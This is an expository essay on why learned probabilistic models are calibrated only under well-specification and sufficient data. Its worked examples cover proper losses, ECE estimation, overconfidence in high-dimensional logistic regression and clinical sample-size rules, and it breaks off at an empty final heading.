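# Why calibrated predictions from a learned model depend on well-specification and sufficient data

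## Calibration and the two assumptions behind it

A probabilistic model outputs probabilities, such as the chance of rain tomorrow or the chance that the next word in a sentence is "bank". The model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that, for example, rain falls on 70% of the days for which it gives a 70% chance of rain. The idea comes from weather forecasting and long predates modern machine learning.

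Learning probabilities from examples does not automatically make them calibrated. The textbook guarantee of calibration rests on two assumptions. The first is well-specification, which means that the model class, the set of predictors the training procedure could return, contains the true probabilities. The second is sufficient data, which means enough examples to find the true probabilities within that class. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) state the guarantee in nearly these terms, but note that forecasting models in practice are generally misspecified and that data are always finite.

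### True chances and stated chances

Let $x$ be an input, $y$ the outcome that follows it, and $p^*(y\mid x)$ the true chance of each outcome given the input, also called the ground-truth conditional distribution. If the only outcomes are 0 and 1, we can write $p^*(x)$ for the true chance of a 1. For example, suppose there are two equally common inputs, a falling barometer (a) and a steady one (b), and outcome 1 is rain. The chance of rain is 0.9 after a and 0.5 after b.

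The "true" chances are the best predictions anyone can make from the input as recorded. A chance of 0.5 after b doesn't mean that the weather on those days is inherently random, since a second instrument might fully separate the wet days from the dry ones. The richer input would then have a different $p^*$.

A predictor $f$ takes an input and returns a probability $f(x)$. The obvious test would be to compare $f$ with $p^*$, except that nobody ever observes a probability, only 0s and 1s. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, start their survey from this difficulty and describe two ways round it: pick the predictor with the lowest loss on observed outcomes, or ask for calibration. The formal condition for calibration is

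$$\mathbb{P}(Y=1\mid f(X)=v)=v\quad\text{for every value } v \text{ that } f \text{ gives.}$$

The true chances are calibrated, because among all inputs whose true chance is $v$, the outcome is 1 a fraction $v$ of the time. In the toy case, the outcome is 1 in 70% of all cases (half of 0.9 plus half of 0.5), so a predictor that ignores the input and always says 0.7 is also perfectly calibrated, even though it is wrong about both a and b. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, gives the same pair of predictors under the heading "Calibration is not accuracy".

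Many other calibrated forecasters fall in between. If you sort the inputs into groups in any way and assign every input its group's average true chance, the resulting predictions are calibrated. Two calibrated forecasters can therefore predict 60% and 30% for the same day without contradiction, because each number is an average over a different set of days.

Calibration is still useful, as an example from Gopalan and Hu shows. Carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1, and getting caught in the rain without one has a loss of 0.9. Someone who knows the true chance of rain should carry the umbrella whenever that chance is at least 0.1. Someone who has only a calibrated forecast should apply the same rule to the forecast, since no other rule based on it does better on average. A calibrated forecast can therefore be used as if it were the true probability, though it may not contain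 much information. For example, someone whose forecast is always 0.7 would carry an umbrella every day.

### Measuring it

Calibration is usually shown with a reliability diagram, which plots actual frequency against predicted probability. A calibrated model's curve lies on the diagonal. A model is overconfident where the outcome it favours happens less often than predicted, and underconfident where that outcome happens more often. Overconfidence puts the curve below the diagonal for forecasts above 0.5 and above the diagonal for forecasts below 0.5.

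The usual one-number summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE, the average vertical gap between the curve and the diagonal:

$$\mathrm{ECE}(f)=\mathbb{E}\,\Big|\,\mathbb{P}(Y=1\mid f(X))-f(X)\,\Big|.$$

The conditional probability in the definition of calibration is hard to estimate directly. A model with finely graded outputs may never give the same number twice, so there is no group of cases from which to calculate a frequency. The common remedy is to divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins, often ten or fifteen, and compare the average forecast with the average outcome in each bin.

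Binning can hide miscalibration. Gopalan and Hu give an example with two equally common inputs, one that always has outcome 0 and one that always has outcome 1. A predictor that says 0.5 for both has an ECE of zero. If its forecasts move slightly in the right direction, to 0.499 and 0.501, the ECE jumps to 0.499, because each forecast now has its own group and the frequencies in those groups are 0 and 1. With an odd number of equal bins, both forecasts fall in the middle bin and the binned error is zero. With an even number, a boundary falls at 0.5 and the binned error is 0.499. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the binned error is never higher than the true ECE and can be lower by an unlimited factor. They also prove that, without assumptions about the data, no number of test cases is enough to certify a low ECE for a model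 whose outputs vary continuously. Test cases can certify a low binned error without such assumptions.

Finite test data have the opposite effect and inflate the measured error. If a perfectly calibrated model makes forecasts that all lie close to 0.5 and is tested on 1,000 cases in ten bins of 100, the frequency in each bin differs from the forecast by about 0.04 on average through chance alone. These differences don't cancel because the measure uses their absolute values, so the measured error is near 0.04 although the true error is zero. That is more than three times the median true error of 0.012 in the test problems with known calibration errors that Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, built from the outputs of 176 real two-outcome classifiers. Most of the estimators that use the same test cases both to fit the curve and to measure the gap overestimated the error in 69 to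 98% of trials.

Their estimator avoids bins. It fits an adjustment to the model's outputs on part of the test data and measures how much this reduces a suitable loss on the rest. An imperfect adjustment misses some of the possible improvement, so the estimate can be too low on average but not too high. The estimator also splits the total calibration error into overconfident and underconfident parts, which the plain ECE doesn't do. A reported calibration error of 0.03 is hard to interpret without the number of bins and test cases.

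With more than two outcomes, strict calibration applies to the list of probabilities as a whole. This is much harder to check, so people commonly check only the highest probability in the list.

### Why log loss leads to the true chances

Training scores each forecast once the outcome is known. The usual score is log loss (also called cross-entropy), which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 0.7 has a loss of about 0.36 nats if the outcome is 1 and about 1.20 nats if it is 0. If the model gave a probability of zero to what happened, the loss is infinite.

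Fix an input and write $q$ for the stated probabilities. The expected log loss of stating $q$, less the expected log loss of stating the truth, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^*}[-\log q(y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^*}[-\log p^*(y)]=\sum_y p^*(y)\log\frac{p^*(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from $p^*$ to $q$. To see that it is never negative, use the fact that $\log t\le t-1$, with equality only at $t=1$. Summing over outcomes with a positive true chance,

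$$-\sum_y p^*(y)\log\frac{p^*(y)}{q(y)}=\sum_y p^*(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p^*(y)}\le\sum_y \big(q(y)-p^*(y)\big)\le 0.$$

So the excess is zero when $q=p^*$ and positive otherwise. Averaged over inputs, the expected log loss of a predictor is the average KL divergence from the truth plus a constant that doesn't depend on the predictor. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the training objective of language models in this form in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, where the input is the preceding text and the outcome is the next token (a word or piece of a word).

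A loss is proper if forecasting the true probabilities minimizes its expected value, and strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. Log loss and the Brier score (the squared distance between forecast and outcome) are strictly proper, but absolute error is not proper. If the true chance is 0.7, the expected absolute error is 0.42 for a forecast of 0.7 and 0.30 for a forecast of 1. Training on absolute error would therefore push the model to forecast 1 if its model class allows it, regardless of the amount of data.

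### Three sources of excess loss

The proof above lets $q$ range over every possible distribution, separately for each input. Real training has a model class to choose from and a finite set of examples to choose by. Write $L(f)$ for expected log loss, $f^\circ$ for the best-in-class model (the member of the class with the lowest expected loss) and $\hat f$ for the member with the lowest average loss on the training examples. Adding and subtracting $L(f^\circ)$ gives

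$$L(\hat f)-L(p^*)=\underbrace{L(f^\circ)-L(p^*)}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{L(\hat f)-L(f^\circ)}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

The approximation error is the average KL divergence from $p^*$ to the best-in-class model. If the class is well-specified, the best-in-class model is $p^*$ itself and the approximation error is zero. If the class is misspecified, more data does not reduce the approximation error. The estimation error is the additional error caused by random variation in the training sample. It shrinks as the number of examples $n$ grows, typically at a rate between $1/\sqrt n$ and $1/n$.

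Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added a third part, the optimisation error $L(\tilde f)-L(\hat f)$. Finding $\hat f$ exactly can take more computing than it is worth, so practitioners stop early and get some other model $\tilde f$. In a particular run, the optimisation error can be negative. Suppose the true probability for $a$ is 0.9, but five observations all came out 1. If training stops when the forecast has moved from 0.5 to 0.9 on its way to 1.0, the forecast is exactly right even though it doesn't fit the examples perfectly.

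How much data is sufficient depends on the model class. In principle, a class can always be made well-specified by making it large enough. A table with a free entry for every possible input, for example, contains the true chances whatever they are. But if the inputs are real numbers and never repeat, each entry gets at most one example, and no amount of data is enough to estimate the chances. Estimation error shrinks only if the class is restrictive enough that examples of some inputs provide information about others.

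Jiao and colleagues describe a theorem that a Transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can represent any set of next-token probabilities exactly with a single layer if its width is on the order of the vocabulary size raised to the power of the text length plus one. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and texts of only ten tokens, that width is about $5\times10^{51}$. A far smaller network might be enough for actual language, which has a great deal of structure, but the theorem gives no reason to think that the networks in use are large enough.

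Bottou and Bousquet present the choice of class as a trade-off, since a larger class lowers approximation error but raises estimation error. The toy case illustrates this if we compare a single constant for both inputs with a table that has a separate entry for each. Squared error is easier to use here because it stays finite. With two observations of each input, the expected excess squared error is 0.083 for the constant and 0.085 for the table, so the constant is very slightly better even though it is the wrong class. With five of each, the excess is 0.057 for the constant and 0.034 for the table. As the data grow, the table's excess goes to zero, while the constant's approaches 0.04. The trade-off is common but not universal, and *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (2023) notes that neural networks can improve on both errors at once.

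### What the assumptions give, and what comes without them

If the class is well-specified, the data are sufficient and the optimiser does its job, all three parts vanish. The trained model then matches $p^*$, and $p^*$ is calibrated. The argument also holds approximately. Within a group of cases with the same forecast, errors in opposite directions cancel, so the ECE cannot exceed the average distance between $f$ and $p^*$. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, bounds that distance in terms of KL divergence. Hence

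$$\mathrm{ECE}(f)\le\mathbb{E}\,|f(X)-p^*(X)|\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\big(L(f)-L(p^*)\big)}.$$

With an excess loss of 0.01 nats, the ECE is at most about 0.07. Both are averages, so the model can give a badly wrong probability on a rare input with little effect on either. Jiao and colleagues similarly caution that one can infer little about a given prompt from a small average divergence without knowing how probable that prompt is.

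The converse does not hold, because a small ECE puts no useful limit on the distance from the truth, as the constant 0.7 shows. A model can also be calibrated when neither assumption holds. Angelopoulos and colleagues analyse a simple form of recalibration, which means adjusting a finished model's outputs with held-out data. The method sorts $n$ fresh examples into $K$ bins by the model's output, then replaces every later output with the observed frequency in its bin. The expected ECE afterwards is at most $\sqrt{K/2n}$, or about 0.03 for ten bins and 5,000 examples. This bound holds for any original model. If the model's outputs are unrelated to the outcome, recalibration replaces them with something close to the base rate in every bin. A misspecified model can also be calibrated after training without this step, if no simple adjustment of its outputs would lower its loss.

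Misspecification removes the guarantee of calibration. The size of the error has little to do with calibration, as inputs a and b show when training has unlimited data but a misspecified model class.

Suppose the model class contains only constant predictions. Expected log loss is lowest at the base rate, 0.7, so training settles on that value. The model is calibrated because it always predicts 0.7 and the outcome occurs 70% of the time. However, the KL divergence between the true distribution and the prediction is about 0.116 nats at input a and 0.087 at input b, an average of about 0.10.

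The class could instead be logistic regression, which puts a weighted sum of the inputs through an S-shaped curve. With a coded as +1, b as −1 and no constant term, the two forecasts must add up to one. The best member forecasts 0.7 for a and 0.3 for b. Its excess loss is exactly the same as before, 0.10 nats, because 0.3 and 0.7 are equally far from b's true probability of 0.5, but the ECE is now 0.2. The model is underconfident at a, where it assigns 0.7 to an outcome that happens 90% of the time. At b it is overconfident, because it assigns 0.7 to outcome 0, which happens half the time.

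The miscalibrated logistic model is better than the constant model in one respect, which is that recalibration can fully correct it. Its outputs for a and b differ, so recalibration can change 0.7 to 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.5, the true probabilities. Recalibration can't improve the constant model, which gives both inputs the same probability. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that, for a proper loss, the calibration error equals the amount by which the best possible recalibration would lower the expected loss. All 0.10 nats of excess loss in the logistic model are therefore calibration error. None of the constant model's excess loss is calibration error; it is all grouping loss, which comes from giving the same probability to inputs with different true chances.

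The free table contains the truth, but it can still be miscalibrated when data are scarce. If it is fit to five observations of what follows *a*, all five are 1s with probability $0.9^5$, about 0.59, and the table's entry is then 1.0. Otherwise the entry is 0.8 or less, since five observations allow only multiples of 0.2. A forecast of 1.0 is overconfident by 0.1, and its log loss becomes infinite the first time a 0 follows *a*. With 100 observations, the chance that all are 1s is about 3 in 100,000, and the entry is typically within about 0.03 of 0.9. More data fix the problem here, although they did not help the other two models.

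| Predictor | Says for a | Says for b | Excess log loss (nats) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chances | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Best constant | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Best logistic model without a constant term | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Free table after five 1s from a (b taken as correct) | 1.0 | 0.5 | infinite | 0.05 |

### Premises usually left silent

Accounts of the guarantee tend to name the two assumptions but overlook the choice of proper loss, which matters when the model class is misspecified. In a well-specified class with plenty of data, all strictly proper losses lead to about the same predictions. Wessel and colleagues note that the continuous ranked probability score, a popular proper loss for forecasts of quantities, tends to give narrower distributions than log loss does. They then fitted three kinds of model to UK wind speeds, from simple formulas to generative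 networks, and even the more flexible ones did not give calibrated forecasts of extreme winds. Adding a penalty to the loss for miscalibration at the extremes improved calibration there but worsened it for ordinary winds, as one would expect from a class that can't fit both.

The other assumption is that the test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. Every expectation in this argument is an average over that distribution, and the training loss doesn't constrain forecasts for inputs that never occur in it. If the distribution changes, a model that was calibrated without giving the right probability for each input can lose its calibration. Suppose the barometer holds steady more often than it used to, so that b now makes up three quarters of all cases. The frequency of outcome 1 falls to 0.6. A model that always predicts 0.7 was perfectly calibrated before and is now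 overconfident by 0.1, even though the chances of outcome 1 given a and given b haven't changed. A model that predicts 0.9 for a and 0.5 for b is still calibrated, and would be under any mix of the two. But if the chance of rain after a falling barometer dropped from 0.9 to 0.6, both models would become overconfident, and the old training data would not reveal the change.

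## Correct model, limited data: logistic regression with many inputs

Logistic regression is a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, especially in medicine, and it is simple enough that mathematicians can calculate how miscalibrated it will be. The model turns a weighted sum of $d$ numerical inputs into a probability:

$$f(x)=\sigma(w\cdot x),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The total $w\cdot x$ is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a 1 to the chance of a 0. A total of 0 corresponds to a 0.5 probability of a 1, a total of 2.2 to 0.90 and a total of 4.6 to 0.99. Training picks the weights $\hat w$ with the lowest average log loss on $n$ examples.

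Suppose the true chances have exactly this form, with some true weights $w^*$. The model class is then well-specified, log loss is proper, and the test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, so only a shortage of data can cause miscalibration. With many inputs, this shortage makes nearly all fitted models too confident, rather than some too confident and others not confident enough.

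### The overconfidence theorem

*Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proves this for inputs that are independent standard normal variables (bell-shaped, with mean 0 and variance 1). As $n$ and $d$ grow together at a fixed small ratio $d/n$, the actual frequency at every stated probability $p$ between 0.5 and 1 falls short of $p$ by an amount that approaches a positive constant. For small ratios the shortfall is about $C_p\cdot d/n$, where $C_p$ depends on $p$ and on the length of $w^*$. When $p$ is below 0.5, the actual frequency exceeds $p$ by the same amount as it falls short at $1-p$. More data per input makes these gaps smaller, but the model remains overconfident.

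The model here is overconfident even though the examples far outnumber the weights, so the popular explanation that the title refers to doesn't apply here. That explanation attributes overconfidence to models having enough parameters to memorise their training data, as deep networks can.

The ECE is also proportional to $d/n$. The general inequality between ECE and excess loss allows an error on the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$, which is much larger when $d/n$ is small, and does not determine whether the predictions are overconfident or underconfident.

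### Where the gap comes from

Take all the inputs to which the fitted model gives the same probability $p$. They share the same fitted total, $\hat w\cdot x=\sigma^{-1}(p)$, but their true totals $w^*\cdot x$ differ. Because the inputs are normal, the true totals within this group are normal too. Write $\|w\|$ for the length of a weight vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and $\theta$ for the angle between $\hat w$ and $w^*$. The actual frequency of outcome 1 in the group is then

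$$\mathbb{E}_Z\left[\sigma\left(\cos\theta\,\frac{\|w^*\|}{\|\hat w\|}\,\sigma^{-1}(p)+\sin\theta\,\|w^*\|\,Z\right)\right],$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. If the fitted weights were exactly right, the angle would be zero, the lengths would be equal and the expression would reduce to $p$.

Suppose the true weights have length 1 and the fitted weights have length 1.2, with $\cos\theta=0.9$, an angle of about 26 degrees. A stated probability of 0.90 corresponds to a fitted total of 2.20. The true totals in this group average $0.9/1.2=0.75$ times that, or 1.65, which corresponds to a probability of 0.84. They scatter around that average with a standard deviation of $\sin\theta=0.44$. The curve $\sigma$ flattens towards 1, so totals above the average raise the probability less than totals below it lower it. Averaging over the scatter therefore brings the frequency down to 0.83.

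The fitted weights in this example are too long and also point in the wrong direction, and either fault alone would make the model overconfident:

| Stated probability | Frequency if the weights are only too long | Frequency if the weights only point the wrong way | Frequency with both faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
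| 0.99 | 0.979 | 0.983 | 0.966 |

A fitted weight vector that is too long exaggerates every total. If the vector points in the wrong direction, part of every fitted total comes from combinations of inputs unrelated to the outcome, so a high fitted total is partly due to chance and the true total tends to be closer to zero. When the model predicts a probability of 0.99, the other outcome happens 3.4% of the time, more than three times the predicted 1%.

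Both faults come from random error in the fitted weights. Each weight's error has a variance of about $4.8/n$ when $\|w^*\|=1$. Each error is small, but together the $d$ errors add about $4.8\,d/n$ to the squared length of the weight vector. Nearly all of this error is perpendicular to $w^*$, because $d-1$ of the $d$ dimensions are perpendicular to it. The error therefore both lengthens the vector and turns it. The fit also stretches the weights along $w^*$ by a factor of about $1+d/n$.

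With 20 examples per input, these approximations give a fitted length of about 1.16 and a cosine of about 0.91, close to the figures in the example. The constants in Bai and colleagues' proof give a gap of about $1.3\,d/n$, or nearly 0.07, at a stated probability of 0.90.

Stronger signals inflate the fitted weights more. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, disputed the common advice that five or ten examples per input are reasonably safe. They simulated 4,000 examples with 800 inputs, or five per input, and let the true log-odds vary with a standard deviation of about 2.2, so that most true probabilities lay between 0.01 and 0.99. The fitted weights centred on 1.5 times their true values. With ten examples per input, the factor was 1.17. Their results and the formula above imply that events predicted with probability 0.90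 happen about 81% of the time with ten examples per input and 69% with five.

Standard software gives little warning of this. In one of Sur and Candès's simulations, the classical formula gave a standard error of 2.66 for an estimated weight, but the estimate's standard deviation across repeated samples was about 4.75.

The bias doesn't seem to depend on the strong assumption that inputs are normal and independent. Sur and Candès found the same stretch of 1.5 with inputs that take the values 0, 1 and 2, like counts of a genetic variant. Zhao, Sur and Candès (2020) proved in *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* that the weights are also too large on average when normal inputs are correlated.

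### Simulations and an image test

Bai and colleagues used simulations to check how well the theorem, which is about infinitely many inputs, applies to a hundred. They set $d=100$ and $\|w^*\|=1$ and used 10,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 400 examples, so $d/n$ ranged from 0.01 to 0.25. They fitted models to five datasets of each size and used the formula to calculate each model's exact calibration curve, so they needed no test cases. The models were overconfident at all four sizes, and more so with less data. The average curves nearly matched the theoretical ones.

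Bai and colleagues also tested real images, for which the true class probabilities are unknown. They used five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, which gave them 25,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each. They fitted a version of logistic regression for several outcomes, and the fitted model was overconfident. Misspecification could explain this, because a weighted sum of pixel values is surely the wrong model for photographs. So they used the fitted model to draw a new, random label for every image and trained a fresh model on those labels. The new labels follow a logistic model by construction, so misspecification can't cause any miscalibration in the second model. The second model was even more overconfident than the first.

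Five classes need four separate sets of 3,072 weights, so this test had only about two images per free weight, far from the regime of the theorem. One possible reason for the greater overconfidence on the artificial labels is that the model that generated them had itself been fitted to limited data. Its weights were probably too large, which would make the signal stronger and the stretching worse.

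### Very few inputs, and too many

Classical statistics keeps $d$ fixed and lets $n$ grow. Bai and colleagues point out that the calibration error then shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and is about equally likely to be positive or negative. This is consistent with their theorem because the error has a chance part, which varies between training samples, and a systematic part proportional to $d/n$. With $\|w^*\|=1$ and 2,000 examples, the chance part at a stated probability of 0.90 is typically about 0.01. The systematic part is nearly 0.07 with 100 inputs, so practically every sample gives an overconfident model. With five inputs it is about 0.003, so an underconfident model is almost as likely as an overconfident one.

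At the other extreme, the data become separable, meaning some weighted sum of the inputs is positive for every training example with outcome 1 and negative for every example with outcome 0. Multiplying those weights by any factor greater than one makes every training forecast more confident and still correct, which lowers the loss. The loss therefore has no minimum, and the weights grow for as long as training continues.

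Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, calculated when data with normally distributed inputs become separable. If the outcomes are coin flips unrelated to the inputs, large datasets are almost certainly separable when there are fewer than two examples per input. Avoiding separability takes more examples per input as the outcome becomes more predictable. If 90% of outcomes equal 1, still with no relation to the inputs, it takes about four. In simulations with 4,000 examples, the change from never separable to always separable was abrupt.

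Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, studied noisy data that became separable below about 2.4 examples per input. Once the data are separable, outcomes given a probability of 0.75 occur only half the time. This happens because the multiplier in the formula goes to zero as $\|\hat w\|$ grows without limit, leaving only the noise term, which averages out at one half. Forecasts as moderate as 0.75 also become very rare, because the model gives nearly every example a probability close to 0 or 1.

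### Why overconfidence is not universal

The logistic curve is only one way of turning a total into a probability. Bai and colleagues repeated the analysis for other smooth S-shaped curves $\sigma$ that are symmetric about zero, again with the correct curve in the model and a loss that matches it. Writing $t=\sigma^{-1}(p)$, they found that the gap per unit of $d/n$ approaches

$$C_p=\sigma'(t)\,t\left(k+\frac{s^2}{\|w^*\|^2}\right)-\tfrac12\,\sigma''(t)\,s^2,$$

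where $k$ measures the stretch along the true direction and $s^2/n$ is the error variance of a single weight. The bracket is always positive, so for $p$ above 0.5 the first term always pushes towards overconfidence. The second term depends on the curvature of $\sigma$. Where the curve bends downwards, $\sigma''$ is negative and the term adds to the overconfidence. Where it bends upwards, scatter in the true totals raises the average probability and works in the opposite direction.

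The logistic curve bends downwards everywhere above zero, so its gap is positive at every $p$ above 0.5. In the example with $\|w^*\|=1$ and $p=0.90$, the first term contributes about 1.16 and the curvature only 0.17. To produce underconfidence, a curve would therefore have to bend upwards quite sharply.

Bai and colleagues constructed one. Up to small adjustments it is

$$\sigma(z)=\tfrac12+\frac{z-\sin z}{4\pi}\quad\text{for } |z|\le 2\pi,$$

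with 0 to the left of that range and 1 to the right. It is almost flat around zero and then steepens. In simulations the fitted model was underconfident, but only for stated probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51. No S-curve can give underconfidence at every level above 0.5, because a curve that levels off at 1 must bend downwards somewhere. So the counterexample settles the question of principle, but an analyst who fits logistic regression without a penalty can safely expect overconfidence if there are many inputs.

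### Penalties and rescaling

The usual remedy is regularisation, which shortens the fitted weights by adding a penalty for large weights, commonly $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$, to the training loss. Shrinking them to the true length isn't enough for calibration, because their direction is still wrong. With $\cos\theta=0.9$ and the correct length of 1, events predicted at 0.90 happen only 87% of the time. Calibration at 0.90 requires a length of about 0.87, so a calibrated model has shorter weights than the true ones.

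Clarté and colleagues show that too heavy a penalty makes the model underconfident. Practitioners normally choose the penalty strength $\lambda$ by trying several values on held-out data. In most of the settings that Clarté and colleagues examined, choosing the value with the lowest log loss gave much less overconfidence than choosing the value with the fewest classification errors, although the order reversed with plentiful, noisy data. The two choices had nearly the same error rate, so accuracy is not a reliable way to choose the penalty that gives better calibration.

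With ten examples per input, logistic regression without a penalty misclassified 17.4% of cases, while the best possible method for that amount of data misclassified 17.3%. That method averages the forecasts of all weight vectors, each in proportion to its probability given the data, and Clarté and colleagues proved that it is calibrated at every level. It requires the noise level and the distribution of the true weights. Overconfidence barely reduced logistic regression's accuracy, so nobody would notice it from the error rate.

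In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues split the log loss into calibration error and refinement error, the loss that remains after the best possible recalibration. They analysed penalised logistic regression on two normally distributed classes and found that the two errors reach their minimum at different values of $\lambda$, so the penalty with the lowest total loss is a compromise between them. As the penalty is relaxed, calibration error tends to reach its minimum first if most inputs are about equally informative, while refinement error tends to do so if a few good inputs are mixed with many poor ones.

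They therefore recommend choosing the penalty that gives the best refinement and correcting calibration afterwards. In their setting, the correction multiplies all the weights by a single number. They call $\|\hat w\|$ the model's confidence level and $\|w^*\|\cos\theta$ its expertise level, and the model is calibrated exactly when the two are equal. In the running example they are 1.2 and 0.9, so multiplying the weights by 0.75 would calibrate the model. In one calculation, with half as many inputs as examples, this procedure lowered the log loss by 2% compared with choosing the penalty by total loss. In other settings the reduction reached 25%.

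Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, used the frequency formula to correct the model's predictions. If the angle between the fitted and true weights is known, the formula gives the actual frequency for every stated probability, and the model can output that frequency instead. In practice the angle is unknown, but methods from the past decade can estimate it from the training data if the analyst knows the S-curve, the strength of the signal and how the inputs vary together. Li and Sur proved that the resulting forecasts are calibrated even when $d$ and $n$ are of similar size, and that no other adjustment of the fitted totals comes closer to the true chances.

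They also showed that Platt scaling, a common recalibration method, leads to the same forecasts under suitable conditions. Platt scaling fits a new slope and intercept to the model's totals on held-out data. The proof covers the probit, an S-curve that closely resembles the logistic curve. Recalibration works so well here because it has two numbers to estimate instead of $d$. But it can't change the weight vector's direction, so the grouping loss remains, and only more data or a better penalty can reduce it.

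### How much data is enough in medicine

Researchers who build clinical risk models have dealt with this problem for decades. They measure it with the calibration slope, found by regressing new outcomes on the model's log-odds. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. This slope is nearly the same quantity as the multiplier in Bai and colleagues' formula, so the running example has a slope of about 0.75.

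Their simplest correction multiplies all the weights by a shrinkage factor $S=(\chi^2-d)/\chi^2$, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $\chi^2$ is twice the improvement in total training log loss over a constant forecast. An input unrelated to the outcome still raises $\chi^2$ by about 1 through chance, so $d$ such inputs would raise it by about $d$. For a model with 12 inputs and a $\chi^2$ of 60, $S$ is 0.8, so the correction cuts the weights by a fifth.

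For a long time the usual guideline on sample size was ten events per input, where an event is a case of the outcome being predicted. A formula by Riley and colleagues has largely replaced it. It gives the sample size at which the expected slope reaches a target, normally 0.9:

$$n=\frac{d}{(S-1)\,\log(1-R^2/S)},$$

where $S$ is now the target and $R^2$ measures how much of the outcome the inputs explain. In an example from *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, a model with ten parameters needs at least 456 patients, about 31 events per parameter. That is 46 patients per parameter, and for a signal of similar strength the theory of Bai and colleagues also gives a figure of about 50. Even then some overconfidence remains: with a slope of 0.9, a stated 0.90 comes true between 87 and 88% of the time.

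The formula recommends too few patients for models that predict well. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2024), in *An evaluation of sample size requirements for developing risk prediction models*, tested it on simulated data with 12 inputs. They measured predictive strength with the c-statistic, the chance that a random patient with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it. When half the patients had the outcome, the formula recommended 1,480 patients for a c-statistic of 0.65 but only 250 for one of 0.85. Reaching the target slope took at least 50% more patients than the formula recommended for a c-statistic of 0.85, and at least twice the recommended number for one of 0.90.

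In *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same shortfall with ten inputs, whether these were normal, skewed or binary. At the recommended sample sizes, strong models often predicted risks close to 0 or 1 for some patients, as if the data were nearly separable. This is consistent with Sur and Candès's result that strong signals stretch the weights more.

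An average slope of 0.9 also doesn't guarantee a good model in any particular study. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) warns that performance can vary so much between samples of the recommended size that the chance of getting near the target is unacceptably low. In their simulations, Liang and colleagues therefore required an average slope of at least 0.90 and at most a 20% chance of a slope below 0.80. Many published models probably fall well short of this standard, since *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* cites a review in which 67% of studies were at high risk of bias because their samples were too small.

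## Unlimited data, wrong model: logistic regression on two overlapping groups

The logistic regressions in the previous section had the right form but too few examples. Logistic regression on a single input can fail in the opposite way, with unlimited examples but the wrong form. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two equally common groups of cases. In the group with outcome 0, the input $x$ is spread evenly from −3 to 1, and in the group with outcome 1, it is spread evenly from −1 to 3.

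An input below −1 can only come from the first group, and an input above 1 only from the second. In between, both groups are equally likely. The true chance of a 1 therefore has two steps:

$$p^*(x)=\begin{cases}0 & x<-1\\ 0.5 & -1\le x\le 1\\ 1 & x>1.\end{cases}$$

Half of all inputs fall in the overlap and a quarter fall on each side of it. A logistic model with one input, $f(x)=\sigma(wx+b)$, is a smooth curve. No choice of slope $w$ and intercept $b$ gives it two steps, so the model class is misspecified.

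### The best logistic curve

The two groups are mirror images of each other, so the best intercept is 0 and both groups have the same average loss. For outcome 1, the log loss at $x$ is $\log(1+e^{-wx})$, and averaging over that group gives

$$L(w)=\tfrac14\int_{-1}^{3}\log\left(1+e^{-wx}\right)dx.$$

This function is convex, and its minimum is where the derivative is zero:

$$\int_{-1}^{3}\frac{x}{1+e^{wx}}\,dx=0.$$

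The numerical solution is $w\approx1.447$. At $x=0.9$, the best model in its class predicts 0.79, but the true chance is 0.5. At $x=1.1$, it predicts 0.83, but the true chance is 1. The model is therefore overconfident at the first input and underconfident at the second, although the two are close together.

The curve always rises, so each forecast comes from exactly one input, and the actual frequency at that forecast is the true probability at that input. The reliability diagram is therefore flat at 0 for forecasts below 0.19, at 0.5 for forecasts from 0.19 to 0.81, and at 1 for forecasts above 0.81. An event predicted with probability 0.80 happens half the time, while one predicted with probability 0.82 always happens. On average, the model is overconfident by 0.17 in the overlap and underconfident by 0.07 outside it. The ECE is 0.118.

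More data only brings the fitted curve closer to this one. The standard deviation of the fitted slope is about $2/\sqrt n$, so the slope is typically within 0.06 of 1.447 with 1,000 examples and within 0.002 with a million.

### What survives misspecification

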